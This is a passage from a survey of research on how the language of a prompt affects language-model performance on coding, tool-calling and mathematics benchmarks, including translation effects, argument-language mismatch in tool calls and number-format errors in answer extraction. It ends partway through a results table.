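If every problem starts in English, a lower score in Japanese could come from the language or from the fact that the Japanese text is a translation. Afrin and colleagues found that English prompts were not always best, but their tasks all started in English too. Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, used three sources that publish their problems in different languages:

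- AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, publishes problems in Japanese and English. The study used 756 of them, in four equal levels of difficulty.
- LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, publishes in English and Chinese. The study used 100 problems.
- BigCodeBench, a set of tasks based on practical programming, is in English. The study used 288 tasks.

For each source, Tokumasu and colleagues used DeepL to translate the English problems into the missing languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The instructions were in the same language as the problem. The researchers had each model write Python code five times for every problem and took the median score. They tested seven models but dropped GitHub Copilot from most of the analysis because its version was unclear.

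The study measured the gap between each model's best and worst language at each level of difficulty. For the closed models, the median gap was 2.7 points on AtCoder, 15.6 on LeetCode and 11.5 on BigCodeBench. For the open models, it was 6.6, 6.3 and 3.6. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the study used DeepSeek-V3.2 through an online service and counts it as closed. A gap between best and worst can't be negative, so noise tends to widen it. The 15.6-point gap on LeetCode is five problems out of 32.

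The table combines the difficulty levels to make the pattern easier to see. It leaves out the smallest model, which solved very few problems in any language. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in English, Japanese and Chinese, in that order.

| Model | AtCoder | LeetCode | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 / 76 / 75 | 78 / 75 / 77 | 29 / 57 / 20 |
| o3-mini | 74 / 82 / 76 | 79 / 65 / 80 | 62 / 57 / 51 |
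| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 / 81 / 81 | 85 / 70 / 85 | 63 / 57 / 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 / 24 / 27 | 38 / 29 / 37 | 42 / 35 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53 / 38 / 49 | 70 / 64 / 70 | 58 / 55 / 55 |

Models usually did best in a language that the platform officially supports. In Japanese, o3-mini scored 8 points higher than in English on AtCoder but 14 points lower on LeetCode. DeepSeek did equally well in both languages on AtCoder but scored 15 points lower in Japanese on LeetCode. A model's general ability in Japanese can't explain this difference between platforms, but AtCoder's Japanese text is official, while LeetCode's was translated for the study. The original language of a problem may therefore matter more than whether the prompt is in English.

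Training data could produce the same pattern. People discuss AtCoder problems and post solutions on Japanese blogs, which the models may have learned from. The problems came from contests 99 to 287 of a weekly series that had reached number 374 by October 2024, so solutions had plenty of time to spread. Tokumasu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the models' ability to understand the language.

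Two other results weaken both explanations. Llama and Qwen did worst in Japanese even on AtCoder, where the Japanese text is official and the Chinese is a translation, so official text evidently doesn't help much if a model is weak in the language. When o3-mini wrote C++ instead of Python, it scored 86% in English and 83% in Japanese, so its Japanese advantage disappeared. Clearer Japanese wording or familiar Japanese explanations should have helped with C++ too.

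GPT-4o scored 28 points higher in Japanese than in English on BigCodeBench, but the gap probably doesn't reflect how well it understood the tasks. Its median program was 38 lines long in Japanese and 16 in English, and the other two closed models solved over 60% of the same English tasks. GPT-4o may have left out part of the required code in English, or the test program may have extracted only part of its answer.

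### Translating the statement into English

Tokumasu and colleagues also tested whether machine translation into a platform's official language could help, using DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4o without human correction. The table shows the median change in score when they translated the problem from Japanese or Chinese into English.

| Source | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | −5.3 | +3.2 |
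| LeetCode | +6.2 | +6.3 |
| BigCodeBench | +2.4 | +0.2 |

The gain for open models on AtCoder makes sense, because they were weak in Japanese. The loss for closed models has more than one cause. o3-mini scored 73% on GPT-4o's translations from Japanese and 74% on the official English, so it mainly lost the advantage it had in Japanese. GPT-4o scored 76% on both the translated and the official English.

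DeepSeek's losses are harder to explain. It scored 80% on AtCoder's official English and only 60% on DeepL's English translation from Japanese, while GPT-4o lost only 4 points on the same text. The loss of AtCoder's original wording is unlikely to explain the drop, because in a separate test DeepSeek solved 80% of the problems after DeepL had translated them into Bulgarian. Something else about those runs may have differed. Without DeepSeek, the median change for the closed models is −3.2 points.

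The same experiment suggests that some of the Japanese LeetCode problems had lost information. When GPT-4o translated the Chinese versions into English, all three closed models scored 84% or 85%. When it translated the Japanese versions, DeepSeek still scored 84%, but GPT-4o fell to 77% and o3-mini to 68%. The models read English both times, so their own weakness in Japanese can't explain the difference. A fault in the Japanese text could explain it, and DeepSeek may have recognised the problems well enough to work around the fault. If so, part of the LeetCode gap comes from faulty translation, even though native speakers had checked the text.

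Tokumasu and colleagues suggest that AtCoder problems translate badly because many are long stories. They classed 37 of 50 difficult AtCoder problems as stories, compared with 16 of 32 on LeetCode, and the typical statement had 12 sentences on AtCoder and 5 on LeetCode. In one problem, two people share a cake cut into 16 slices, and neither may take two adjacent slices. Both can have what they want if neither asks for more than eight. The model's program also required that no more than eight slices remain, as if the rule applied to the leftovers. Story elements seemed to contribute to 20 of the 50 DeepSeek failures that the researchers read. This shows that stories can confuse a model, but not that they confuse it more in one language than another.

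### Five languages with less data

For the Bulgarian test, Tokumasu and colleagues had DeepL translate the AtCoder problems into five languages with less than 1% as much web text as English. No native speakers checked the translations. Combining the four difficulty levels gives these percentages of solved problems:

| Model | Official English | Thai | Slovak | Finnish | Bulgarian | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
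| GPT-4o | 76 | 50 | 64 | 55 | 18 | 25 |
| o3-mini | 74 | 63 | 49 | 54 | 51 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 69 | 71 | 69 | 80 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53 | 36 | 38 | 8 | 31 | 32 |

Tokumasu and colleagues conclude that even strong models have a language bias. They suggest that Bulgarian may be harder because models break it into more pieces than Slovak or Finnish. But DeepSeek did best in Bulgarian, and GPT-4o did almost as badly in Norwegian, which uses the Latin script.

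All the models received the same translations, so DeepSeek's 80% in Bulgarian shows that most of the translated problems were solvable. GPT-4o's 18% must come from GPT-4o or from the way the study ran and scored it. It would be surprising if GPT-4o understood Norwegian much worse than Thai.

The label "low-resource" also overstates how little data these languages have. In the classification that Peng and colleagues use, Finnish is in the second-highest of six classes and Bulgarian is in the third-highest. The results are weak evidence about Yoruba, for which both the translations and the models would probably be worse.

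### Comments in real code

A programmer who works in Greek or Chinese may also want a model to write comments in that language. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, collected 500 code files from GitHub for each of five natural languages. They removed one comment from each file and used five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to fill it in. Native speakers who could program judged the 12,500 generated comments.

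CodeGemma, the best model in English, wrote a correct comment in 81% of the English files, 60% of the Dutch, 54% of the Polish, 52% of the Greek and 11% of the Chinese. Another 44% of its Chinese comments were partly correct. The other models, including CodeQwen, which was trained on Chinese text, scored between 4% and 17% in Chinese.

The models' Chinese comments contained many errors of meaning but few linguistic errors. Across all five models, the judges found 2,915 errors of meaning in Chinese and 786 in English. They found only 17 linguistic errors in Chinese, compared with 66 in English and 979 in Greek. In 413 cases, a Chinese comment left out details that the original had included, which happened only 19 times in English.

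Each language has different files, so the comparison is not parallel. A correct comment had to contain everything in the original, so the Chinese files were harder if their programmers had written more detailed comments. The models were also given the first three tokens of the original comment, because otherwise they wrote almost entirely in English. Three tokens may reveal more of a comment in one language than in another. CodeGemma did badly on these Chinese files, but it is unclear how much of the fall from 81% to 11% was due to the language.

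### Tasks by native-speaking programmers

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 coding tasks based on problems that programmers meet when they work with languages other than English. It has 30 tasks in each of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish. Native-speaking programmers wrote the instructions in their own language, although an AI agent helped create about 10% of the tasks. The model works as an agent on the command line, and a program tests the result.

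In one Japanese task, the agent has to fit log messages into a display 40 columns wide. Some characters take up two columns, others one, and certain invisible characters none, but Python's `len()` counts each character as one. Some Japanese characters also exist in two versions that look the same but have different codes. A common clean-up step merges them, which changes text the agent was only supposed to reformat. The instructions mention none of this, because a Japanese programmer would expect it, but the tests check for it.

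One Czech task is to write a script that breaks sentences into lines. Czech typography doesn't allow one-letter words such as *k*, *s* and *z* to end a line. The instructions list a few such rules and require the script to follow all the standard ones, and the tests include cases that the examples don't show.

Translated HumanEval problems can't reveal these failures, because a model could understand a Czech description of `all_prefixes` and still produce badly typeset Czech. Other tasks in the benchmark involve old file encodings, Turkish capital letters and the Islamic calendar.

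GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 63.1%, followed closely by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4, released a month earlier than GPT-5.5, scored 31.9 points lower. Models are improving so quickly that these results from spring 2026 may already understate what current models can do.

The pass rate is also low partly by design. Candidates had to show that they could write tasks that challenge language models, and fewer than 10% passed this assessment. So the 63.1% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 fails more than a third of ordinary requests from, for example, Korean programmers.

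#### The effect of English instructions

Each task comes with an English translation of its instructions. Kim and colleagues used these translations to test the three leading models in three languages with different scripts, changing the instruction language but keeping the data and tests the same. English instructions changed the pass rate by at most 7 points, and by less than 5 in six of the nine comparisons. The models therefore seem to have had more trouble with the local rules and data than with reading the instructions. But each comparison covers only 30 tasks, so it could miss an effect of a few points.

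Translated benchmarks have given less consistent results. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hofman and others in which translating English software repair tasks into ten languages lowered the average score by only 1.3% in relative terms. They also cite a 2024 study by Wang and others that found a drop of at least 13% when short coding problems were in Chinese.

#### Why the scores for each language are not comparable

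GPT-5.5 passed 74.0% of the Spanish tasks, while all three leading models passed about 50% to 53% of the German and Hindi ones. German has far more training data than Serbian, yet GPT-5.5 scored 72.7% in Serbian, so the ranking of languages by score doesn't reflect how well models know them.

The task writers in each language wrote different tasks. Twenty of the Korean tasks are in the category for cultural and other local knowledge, compared with five of the Serbian ones. Half of the Serbian tasks involve converting text, which the models generally did better on. Kim and colleagues call the comparisons between languages "descriptive rather than controlled". With 30 tasks per language, a score's standard error can also reach about nine points.

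The difficulty ratings can't correct for this. Kim and colleagues rated a task as easy if the six models passed it often enough, which they did for 8 Hindi tasks and 17 Turkish tasks. The Hindi tasks may be harder, or the models may be worse at Hindi, but the ratings would look the same either way. The benchmark also has no matching set of tasks from English-speaking programmers, so it can't measure a performance gap between languages.

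### Combining translated and native tasks

The builders of a Hindi coding benchmark could use some problems first written in English and some first written in Hindi, and translate each set into the other language. If a model does worse in Hindi only on the problems that started in English, the translation or the model's training data may be responsible. If it does worse in Hindi on both sets, the cause is more likely to be that the model is weaker in Hindi. New problems are best because models can't have seen their solutions.

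Tasks that involve Hindi text, such as sorting names or correcting damaged files, need a separate score, like other native items. Testing a model again with the instructions translated into English and the Hindi files unchanged would show whether it fails because it can't follow the request or because it can't handle the text.

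## Handling English tool names and argument values in agent tasks

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling tools such as a weather service or a booking system. Tool names, like function names in code, usually stay in English because other software relies on them. But a tool call also contains argument values, which are details that the model takes from the user's request and can write in English or in the user's language.

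### One request, two possible calls

Suppose a user asks in Arabic what the weather will be like in Cairo over the next three days:

```text
كيف سيكون الطقس في القاهرة خلال الأيام الثلاثة القادمة؟
```

The developer has given the model this tool:

```text
get_weather(city, days)
    Returns the weather forecast.
    city: name of the city
    days: number of days
```

The model doesn't contact the weather service itself. It writes a call, and another program sends the call to the service. Both of these calls express the request correctly:

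```python
get_weather(city="Cairo", days=3)
get_weather(city="القاهرة", days=3)
```

Many scoring programs compare each value with an answer key. If the key contains only "Cairo", the second call fails, even though the model interpreted the Arabic correctly, chose the right tool and gave the right number of days.

Whether the model should fail depends on the weather service. If the service looks cities up in a list of English names, the second call finds nothing and the user gets no forecast. If it also accepts Arabic names, both calls return the same forecast, and the lost mark is a benchmark artefact. Some values shouldn't be in English. If the user asks the agent to text a relative that dinner is at eight, an English message is probably a mistake, even if the translation is good.

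### Arabic requests and English tools

*Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026) tests all eight combinations of English and Arabic for the user's request, the system prompt and the tool description. Its test data is a largely machine-made translation of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used English test of tool calls. BFCL's 14 task types include choosing between tools, making several calls at once, recognising that no tool fits, and keeping track of a conversation.

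All five models had published weights: Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b and three versions of Qwen3. Two of the Qwen3 models were tested both with their built-in format for tool calls and with instructions to write the call as ordinary text. There were 784 runs in total. For each part of the prompt, these form 392 pairs that differ only in the language of that part.

| Part that changes language | English scored higher | Arabic scored higher | Tied |
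|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 350 | 10 | 32 |
| Tool description | 322 | 37 | 33 |

The language of the system prompt mattered much less. English system prompts also had a statistically significant advantage, but most pairs of scores were close.

These counts show how consistent the English advantage was, not how large it was, because a win by one point counts as much as a win by forty. Kubrak and colleagues put the average drop with Arabic requests at 5–10%, but the drops that they describe for particular tasks are mostly larger. Where the model had to make several calls or choose between tools, accuracy fell from 70–95% to 50–75%. In longer conversations, it was often below 40% in English and below 20% in Arabic. (gpt-oss-20b could not make several calls at once and scored zero on four task types in both languages, which accounts for half of the ties in the first row.)

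Results were worst when both the request and the tools were in Arabic. Kubrak and colleagues conclude that the models fundamentally match requests to tools in English. On their account, a model does best when it can translate the Arabic request internally and match it with an English tool, and an Arabic tool description adds a second source of error.

#### Other explanations for the result

The experiment measured only scores, so the idea that the models translate internally is a guess. Errors in the Arabic translation could produce much the same pattern. All five models received the same Arabic text, with minimal human checking, so one bad translation could make every model fail the same task. That would help explain why scores were so consistently higher in English.

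Translation quality can make a large difference in agent tasks. In LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, models averaged 20.7 points higher on a checked and culturally adapted version of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, than on a machine-translated version. LILT sells translation services, and adapting the tasks may also have made some of them easier, so the gap probably doesn't reflect translation error alone. It is still larger than the entire average drop in the Arabic experiment.

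The Arabic tool descriptions also contained Arabic parameter names, which a model could miscopy, as it could function names in Devanagari. The 322 wins for English tools therefore reflect both the difficulty of copying these names and the difficulty of reading the descriptions.

Exact matching is another possible cause. The scoring program checked the precise values in each call, and Kubrak and colleagues don't say whether they translated the expected values. If the answer key kept "Cairo", a model that answered "القاهرة" was marked wrong. Arabic tool descriptions might also encourage models to write values in Arabic. Models would then score worst on Arabic requests with Arabic tools, even if they had no trouble matching the requests to the tools.

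The pattern across tasks fits this explanation fairly well. Suppose an Arabic request adds a 10% chance of a value in the wrong language to each call. A task with one call then loses about 10% of its successes, while a task with three calls loses about 27%. Accuracy did fall most on tasks with several calls, but this would also happen if the models found Arabic harder to understand. Accuracy also fell on tasks where the model only has to judge whether any tool is relevant. Those tasks have no values to match, so values in the wrong language are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

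The results also depend on which models were tested. Llama 3.3 doesn't officially support Arabic, and two of the Qwen3 models have only 4 billion parameters. One of these, a version that reasons before it answers, beat the ordinary version in 96 of 112 comparisons, with clear gains on Arabic requests, and ranked first of all five models in both languages. The best models now available also reason before answering and are far larger, so the Arabic penalty may be much smaller for them. In Terminal-Bench-LILT, switching to English instructions made little difference to leading models, though that comparison did not include Arabic.

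### Where the GPT-5 figures come from

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5's error rate rises from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese. The result comes from an experiment in *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026), which also covered Hindi and the low-resource language Igbo. The table shows the percentage of tool calls that failed.

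| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

Luo and colleagues used a part of BFCL where the model reads one request and chooses among several tools. GPT-5 translated the requests, and speakers of each language checked the translations. Tool names, descriptions and expected values all stayed in English, and a call passed only if its tool name, parameter names and values exactly matched the answer key.

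Most of the extra errors in Chinese and Hindi came from argument values written in the user's language. The model had usually chosen the right tool and given a value with the right meaning. The 15-point rise for GPT-5 therefore does not measure how much worse it understands Chinese than English.

Luo and colleagues tested this with a mixed version of each request, in which the words needed for the values stayed in English and the rest was in the target language. Errors fell sharply, and some models, including GPT-5, sometimes did as well as in English or better. This is good evidence that the language of the values was the main problem, but weaker evidence that the models understood the rest of the request just as well, because an English phrase in a Chinese sentence shows the model which words to copy.

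Exact matching also causes problems in English. When Luo and colleagues paraphrased the English requests, errors rose substantially because the new wording no longer matched the answer key. GPT-5 also failed more often in English than Granite 4.0-H-Small, a much less capable model. This may be because GPT-5 worded the values more freely, since it seems unlikely that it understood the requests worse.

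Some of the translated items were almost impossible to pass. Many languages have no equivalent of "queen-size bed", so the checkers accepted translations that meant "a large bed". The answer key still required the original English phrase, so a model that correctly translated "a large bed" failed.

#### Why Igbo had fewer errors than Chinese

GPT-5 made fewer errors in Igbo (20.0%) than in Hindi (25.5%) or Chinese (28.5%), although it has seen far less Igbo text. The models rarely copied Igbo words into argument values, so they mostly avoided the most common error in the other two languages. More of their Igbo errors came from misunderstanding the request.

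Luo and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to reuse words from a high-resource language. Script may also be a reason. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so a name such as "New York" can look the same in an Igbo request as in the English key, while Chinese and Hindi use their own scripts. A model that copied the name from the request would pass in Igbo and fail in Chinese. Under either explanation, the ranking of languages by error rate is weak evidence of which language the models understand best.

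#### Telling the model to use English

The simplest remedy was to add "IMPORTANT: Pass all parameter values in English" to the system prompt. This reduced the number of values in the wrong language, but some models followed it much more reliably than others. GPT-5 made substantially fewer such errors, while Granite hardly improved.

Translating the whole request into English first generally worked better than translating the values afterwards, because the translator had the context. Neither method brought scores back to the English level, partly because translation often produced a synonym of the expected value, which failed the exact match. In Igbo, these methods had little to correct and sometimes made the results worse.

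### Argument language mismatch

A very low score is especially hard to interpret on its own. *MASSIVE-Agents*, by Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, tested 21 models on tool calls in 52 languages. The best model scored 57.37% in English and 6.81% in Amharic. We can't tell from the Amharic score alone whether the model misunderstood the request, chose the wrong tool or wrote a value in a form that the answer key didn't contain.

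*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool call into five steps to find where it fails. A model passes a step only if it passed all the earlier ones. The paper uses the term "argument language mismatch" for a call that has the right tool and parameter names but a value in the wrong language. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, before any extra training.

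| Step | Question | Turns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation detection | Did the model recognise that it should call a tool? | 99.6% |
| Tool selection accuracy | Did it choose the right tool? | 91.5% |
| Argument completion accuracy | Did it include every required parameter? | 91.5% |
| Argument language consistency | Are the text values in the user's language? | 52.3% |
| Function call match | Does the whole call match the key, exactly or in meaning? | 32.3% |

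The model lost 39 percentage points at the language step, far more than at any other. A developer who saw only the last figure, 32.3%, might conclude that the model was bad at choosing tools, although it chose the right tool more than 90% of the time.

These figures overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because Chauhan and colleagues kept only 832 turns, about 16% of the dataset, in which at least one value had a translation or the untrained model had already used the wrong language. The translated languages were Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, which are all well resourced and written in Latin script, so the figures provide no evidence about Arabic or Amharic.

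Training on Spanish examples raised language consistency to 79.1% and complete matches to 67.4%. This suggests the model could already write the values in Spanish and mostly needed to learn that it should. However, the training also lowered accuracy on English mathematics problems from 70.8% to 62.2%.

### Two benchmarks with opposite rules

Chauhan and colleagues expect values in the user's language unless the tool description requires another. Luo and colleagues expect English. One of the examples in Chauhan and colleagues' work is a Spanish request to book a flight to Paris for tomorrow, and the two rules give opposite verdicts on it:

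| Call | Values in English (Luo and colleagues) | Values in the user's language (Chauhan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| `book_flight(destination="Paris", date="tomorrow")` | Right | Wrong |
| `book_flight(destination="París", date="mañana")` | Wrong | Right |

A model that always writes values in English would score well under one rule and badly under the other, with no change in its ability. The two benchmarks can therefore rank the same models differently, even though their tasks are similar and both teams started from BFCL.

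Luo and colleagues present English values as a common convention in current systems, not as the best design. English values make sense for a database with English entries, but values in the user's language suit a shopping list or a message that the user will read later. For a flight, neither call looks ideal, since a booking system would more likely need an airport code and a numeric date.

In both cases the model has to guess the convention unless it is stated. A wrong guess can still matter to users, because many real tool descriptions are just as vague. But guessing wrong is a different weakness from not understanding Spanish or Chinese, and a more precise tool description may fix it.

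### Tools that accept both languages

*SEATauBench* avoids the problem by converting values before the tool runs. It adapts an English test in which an agent helps a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a phone company. The agent must follow the company's rules and use its tools, and succeeds if it completes the task and leaves the database in the right state. If the agent chooses a Thai option from a translated tool description, a program replaces it with the English value that the database uses.

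Three agents (GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5) attempted the tasks with more or less of the material in Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino or Chinese:

| Material in the target language | Mean success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Conversation with the customer | 0.61 |
| Tool descriptions | 0.55 |
| Conversation, tool descriptions, company rules and database text | 0.51 |

Changing only the conversation lowered success by one point, much less than changing the user's request did in the Arabic and Chinese experiments. One likely reason is that the agent can recover from a mistake. If it searches for a product under a Thai name and finds nothing, it can try again with the English name, which it couldn't do in a test that scores a single call.

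The drop to 0.55 with translated tool descriptions is less informative than it looks, because that average leaves out one of the three agents, apparently Kimi-K2.5, the strongest. The other two averaged 0.58 in English, so their drop is about three points. Kimi averaged 0.780 with translated tool descriptions and 0.755 with English ones. Translated descriptions did not appear to hurt the strongest agent, which weakens the idea that models in general can match requests only to English tools. Tool names stayed in English in this test, unlike the parameter names in the Arabic test.

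#### Tools in several languages at once

*SEATauBench* also mixed the languages of the tool descriptions. It started with English tools, then gave three of them Thai descriptions, another three Vietnamese ones, and so on, until there were five languages including English. Mean success for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B fell from 0.68 to 0.55. Most of the drop came when Thai was added, and the later languages made little difference.

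The starting figure of 0.68 is doubtful. In the full English results, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.69 and Qwen3-235B averaged 0.48, for a combined average of 0.58. If 0.58 is the right starting point, mixing languages lowered the score by three points instead of 13.

#### Problems that conversion does not solve

The simulated customer is also a language model and can make mistakes, such as giving the agent wrong information. It made critical errors in 21.0% of the English conversations and 23.1–30.8% of those in the fully translated version. The customer's higher error rate may therefore explain part of the agent's lower success in that version.

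Inconsistent translation can also break a lookup. In 2,849 of 14,890 translated order items, the product name differed from the name in the translated catalogue. *SEATauBench* corrected these names in a later release, but the published scores come from the uncorrected version. The mismatches were probably not the main reason that the shop was the hardest of the three settings for every agent in the fully translated version. Filipino had only 140 mismatches and Vietnamese had 820, yet Qwen3-235B did slightly worse on the Filipino shop tasks (0.26) than on the Vietnamese ones (0.29).

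With the values converted, agents gave wrong arguments less than once per 100 turns in the fully translated version, but they missed a required action and broke a company rule about six times each per 100 turns.

### Checking the outcome instead of the call

A benchmark can also check only what the agent achieved and ignore the wording of individual calls. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,600 office tasks in English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. An agent might have to find receipts in a set of emails, fill in an expenses sheet and write to a manager. Each task comes with 20 distracting files, such as old versions of the right document.

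The team wrote outlines of users and situations for each language, generated the tasks and files from them, and had people who know the language and culture check the results. The agent succeeds only if the final files meet every requirement and all other files are unchanged. The best of nine models succeeded on 49.2% of the tasks and the worst on 10.8%.

This method suits tasks in which several sequences of calls lead to the same result. Language can still affect the score, because some checks search the final files for particular words or spreadsheet values. An agent that enters "Cairo" in an Arabic spreadsheet, for example, could fail.

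All nine models did best in English and worst in Chinese. But each language has its own tasks, as in Terminal-Bench-LILT, so the Chinese tasks may be harder. The agreement between models doesn't rule this out, since harder tasks would lower every model's score.

### Writing and scoring a multilingual tool benchmark

The cheapest improvement is to state the required language of each value in the tool description. A general instruction to write all values in English would spoil a message to an Arabic-speaking relative, so the rule has to be specific to each parameter:

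```text
get_weather(city, days)
    city: English name of the city, for example "Cairo"
    days: whole number

send_message(recipient, text)
    recipient: name exactly as in the user's contact list
    text: message in the language of the user's request,
          unless the user asks for another language
```

A benchmark for an existing product should use the product's real tool descriptions, even if they are vague. Running a second version with clear descriptions would show how much the developer could gain by rewriting them.

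If the real service accepts several forms of a value, the answer key should list them all. For the Cairo example, the key could include "Cairo", "Cairo, Egypt" and "القاهرة". Fixed codes for currencies, airports and dates make the list shorter. The builder can check a doubtful form by sending it to the service, or to a copy of the service if the call would change something. Longer values, such as the text of a message, need a human or an LLM judge to compare their meaning.

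Tool choice and argument values need separate scores. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) reports one score for choosing the tool and another for matching each combination of tool, parameter and value, using real services from 40 countries. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also separates out how the model handles what the tool returns, which was the main weakness in its tests. Chauhan and colleagues' language step is worth adding to a multilingual benchmark, with the expected language specified for each parameter.

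The builder can measure the effect of exact matching without running the model again, by scoring the saved calls twice. The strict score accepts only the value in the key, and the lenient score accepts any value with the right meaning in any language. The part of the gap that comes from the form of the values is then

$$V_L = G_L^{strict} - G_L^{lenient}$$

Suppose a model scores 85% in English and 65% in Arabic under the strict rule, and 90% and 84% under the lenient one. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 6, so 14 points of it come from the form of the argument values. Those 14 points are an artefact if the real service would have accepted the rejected values, and a real product failure if it would not. Scoring English under both rules matters because the strict rule rejects paraphrased values in English too.

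To find other causes, the builder should change one part of the prompt at a time, as Kubrak and colleagues did with requests, system prompts and tool descriptions. Parameter names need a condition separate from the descriptions. Tool results also need their own, because reading an Arabic error message is a different task from reading an Arabic request. Testing every combination of these five parts in two languages takes 32 runs per task, while starting with everything in English and changing each part alone takes six. The builder can then add combinations where two changes might affect each other, such as an Arabic request with an Arabic tool description.

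## Scoring answers in other languages, digits and number formats

Even when a test has native instructions, good translations and neutral names, English can still distort the results through scoring. A program that looks for the final answer may treat every dot as a decimal point, as in English. An LLM judge may assess English replies more accurately than Telugu ones.

### Faulty questions in a mathematics benchmark

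Professional translators put MGSM's 250 English problems into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Every answer is a whole number. *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a re-analysis that Google researchers published in November 2025, gave each problem once to 11 models, with prompts entirely in the target language. In French, for example, models were asked to give their reasoning and then a last line with "Réponse:" and a whole number.

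In the first results, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. French was the worst language for five of the 11 models, which was odd because they were almost certainly trained on far more French than Swahili.

Some questions changed meaning in translation. In one, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that. The German version discounted every glass after the first. Four glasses cost 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = $16 in English and 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = $14 in German, so a model that answered the German question correctly was marked wrong. Another German question omitted the word "not" and asked how many girls were in the scouts instead of how many were not.

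To find such errors, the researchers looked for translated questions that most of the strong models failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated these, and Gemini also checked that the new versions kept all the relevant facts. The models then answered the new versions. If they still failed, the researchers repeated the process, or reworded the English original if they considered it ambiguous.

In all, they revised 22 of the 250 English questions. In one question, Adrien's salary of $40,000 was 30% higher than Lylah's, both salaries rose by 40%, and the task was to find their new total. Lylah earned 40,000 / 1.3 = $30,769, so the total is about $99,077, but the answer key had $95,200. That figure is right only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien, since (40,000 + 28,000) × 1.4 = 95,200. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One was about how long a job would take but didn't specify minutes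 or seconds, and the listed answer to another was right only if starfish count as fish.

### Running the extraction rule by hand

The other source of error was answer extraction, the rule that finds the final answer in a reply. The researchers had started with the rule from a widely used version of the benchmark on Kaggle, a data science site. It works like this:

1. Find the answer label for the language, such as "Réponse", and keep only the text after it. If the label is missing, return nothing.
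2. Delete all commas.
3. Take the last number, treating a dot as a decimal point.
4. If the number contains a dot, delete any zeros at the end, and then the dot if it comes last.

Suppose the right answer is 2000 and a French reply ends with "Réponse: 2.000", using the dot to separate thousands. Step 1 keeps "2.000", and step 2 finds no commas. Step 3 treats the dot as a decimal point, so step 4 removes the zeros and then the dot, leaving "2". The program compares 2 with 2000 and marks a correct answer wrong.

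Bengali has its own digits, in which 18 is written ১৮. If a reply ends with "উত্তর: ১৮", the label is correct and step 3 finds the number, because Python's symbol for a digit also covers digits in other scripts. But the program then compares "১৮" with "18" as text, and they don't match.

The researchers' new rule ignores the label. It takes the last run of digits, dots, commas and spaces in the reply, removes the spaces, drops ".00" or ",00" from the end, and deletes any remaining dots and commas. For Bengali, it also replaces each digit with its usual equivalent. Here are both rules applied to some possible endings:

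| End of the reply | Right answer | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Réponse: 2.000 | 2000 | 2 | 2000 |
| Réponse: 2 000 | 2000 | 000 | 2000 |
| Réponse: 18,00 € | 18 | 1800 | 18 |
| La réponse est 18 | 18 | nothing | 18 |
| উত্তর: ১৮ | 18 | ১৮ | 18 |
| Réponse: 18.0 | 18 | 18 | 180 |
| 答え: 2万 | 20000 | 2 | 2 |

The fourth reply fails under the old rule because "réponse" starts with a lowercase letter. Both rules get the last reply wrong, which is in Japanese and uses 万, meaning ten thousand. The new rule also turns 18.0 into 180. It works well enough for MGSM, where all answers are whole numbers, and the researchers don't claim that it would work elsewhere.

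A language's number conventions aren't enough to predict where a scoring rule will fail. German also uses a dot between thousands, yet the new rule didn't change any model's German score. The models presumably wrote 2000 without a separator, since the prompt asked for a whole number. The French prompt made the same request, but GPT-5's French score rose by 10 points. The researchers attributed this to French number formats, though missing labels could also have contributed.

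### Separating translation from extraction

The researchers scored every model on both the old and the corrected questions, applying the old and the new rule to each set. The table shows the cross-language gaps in percentage points for six cases.

| Model and language | Old questions, old rule | New rule only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
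| DeepSeek V3, French | 7.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
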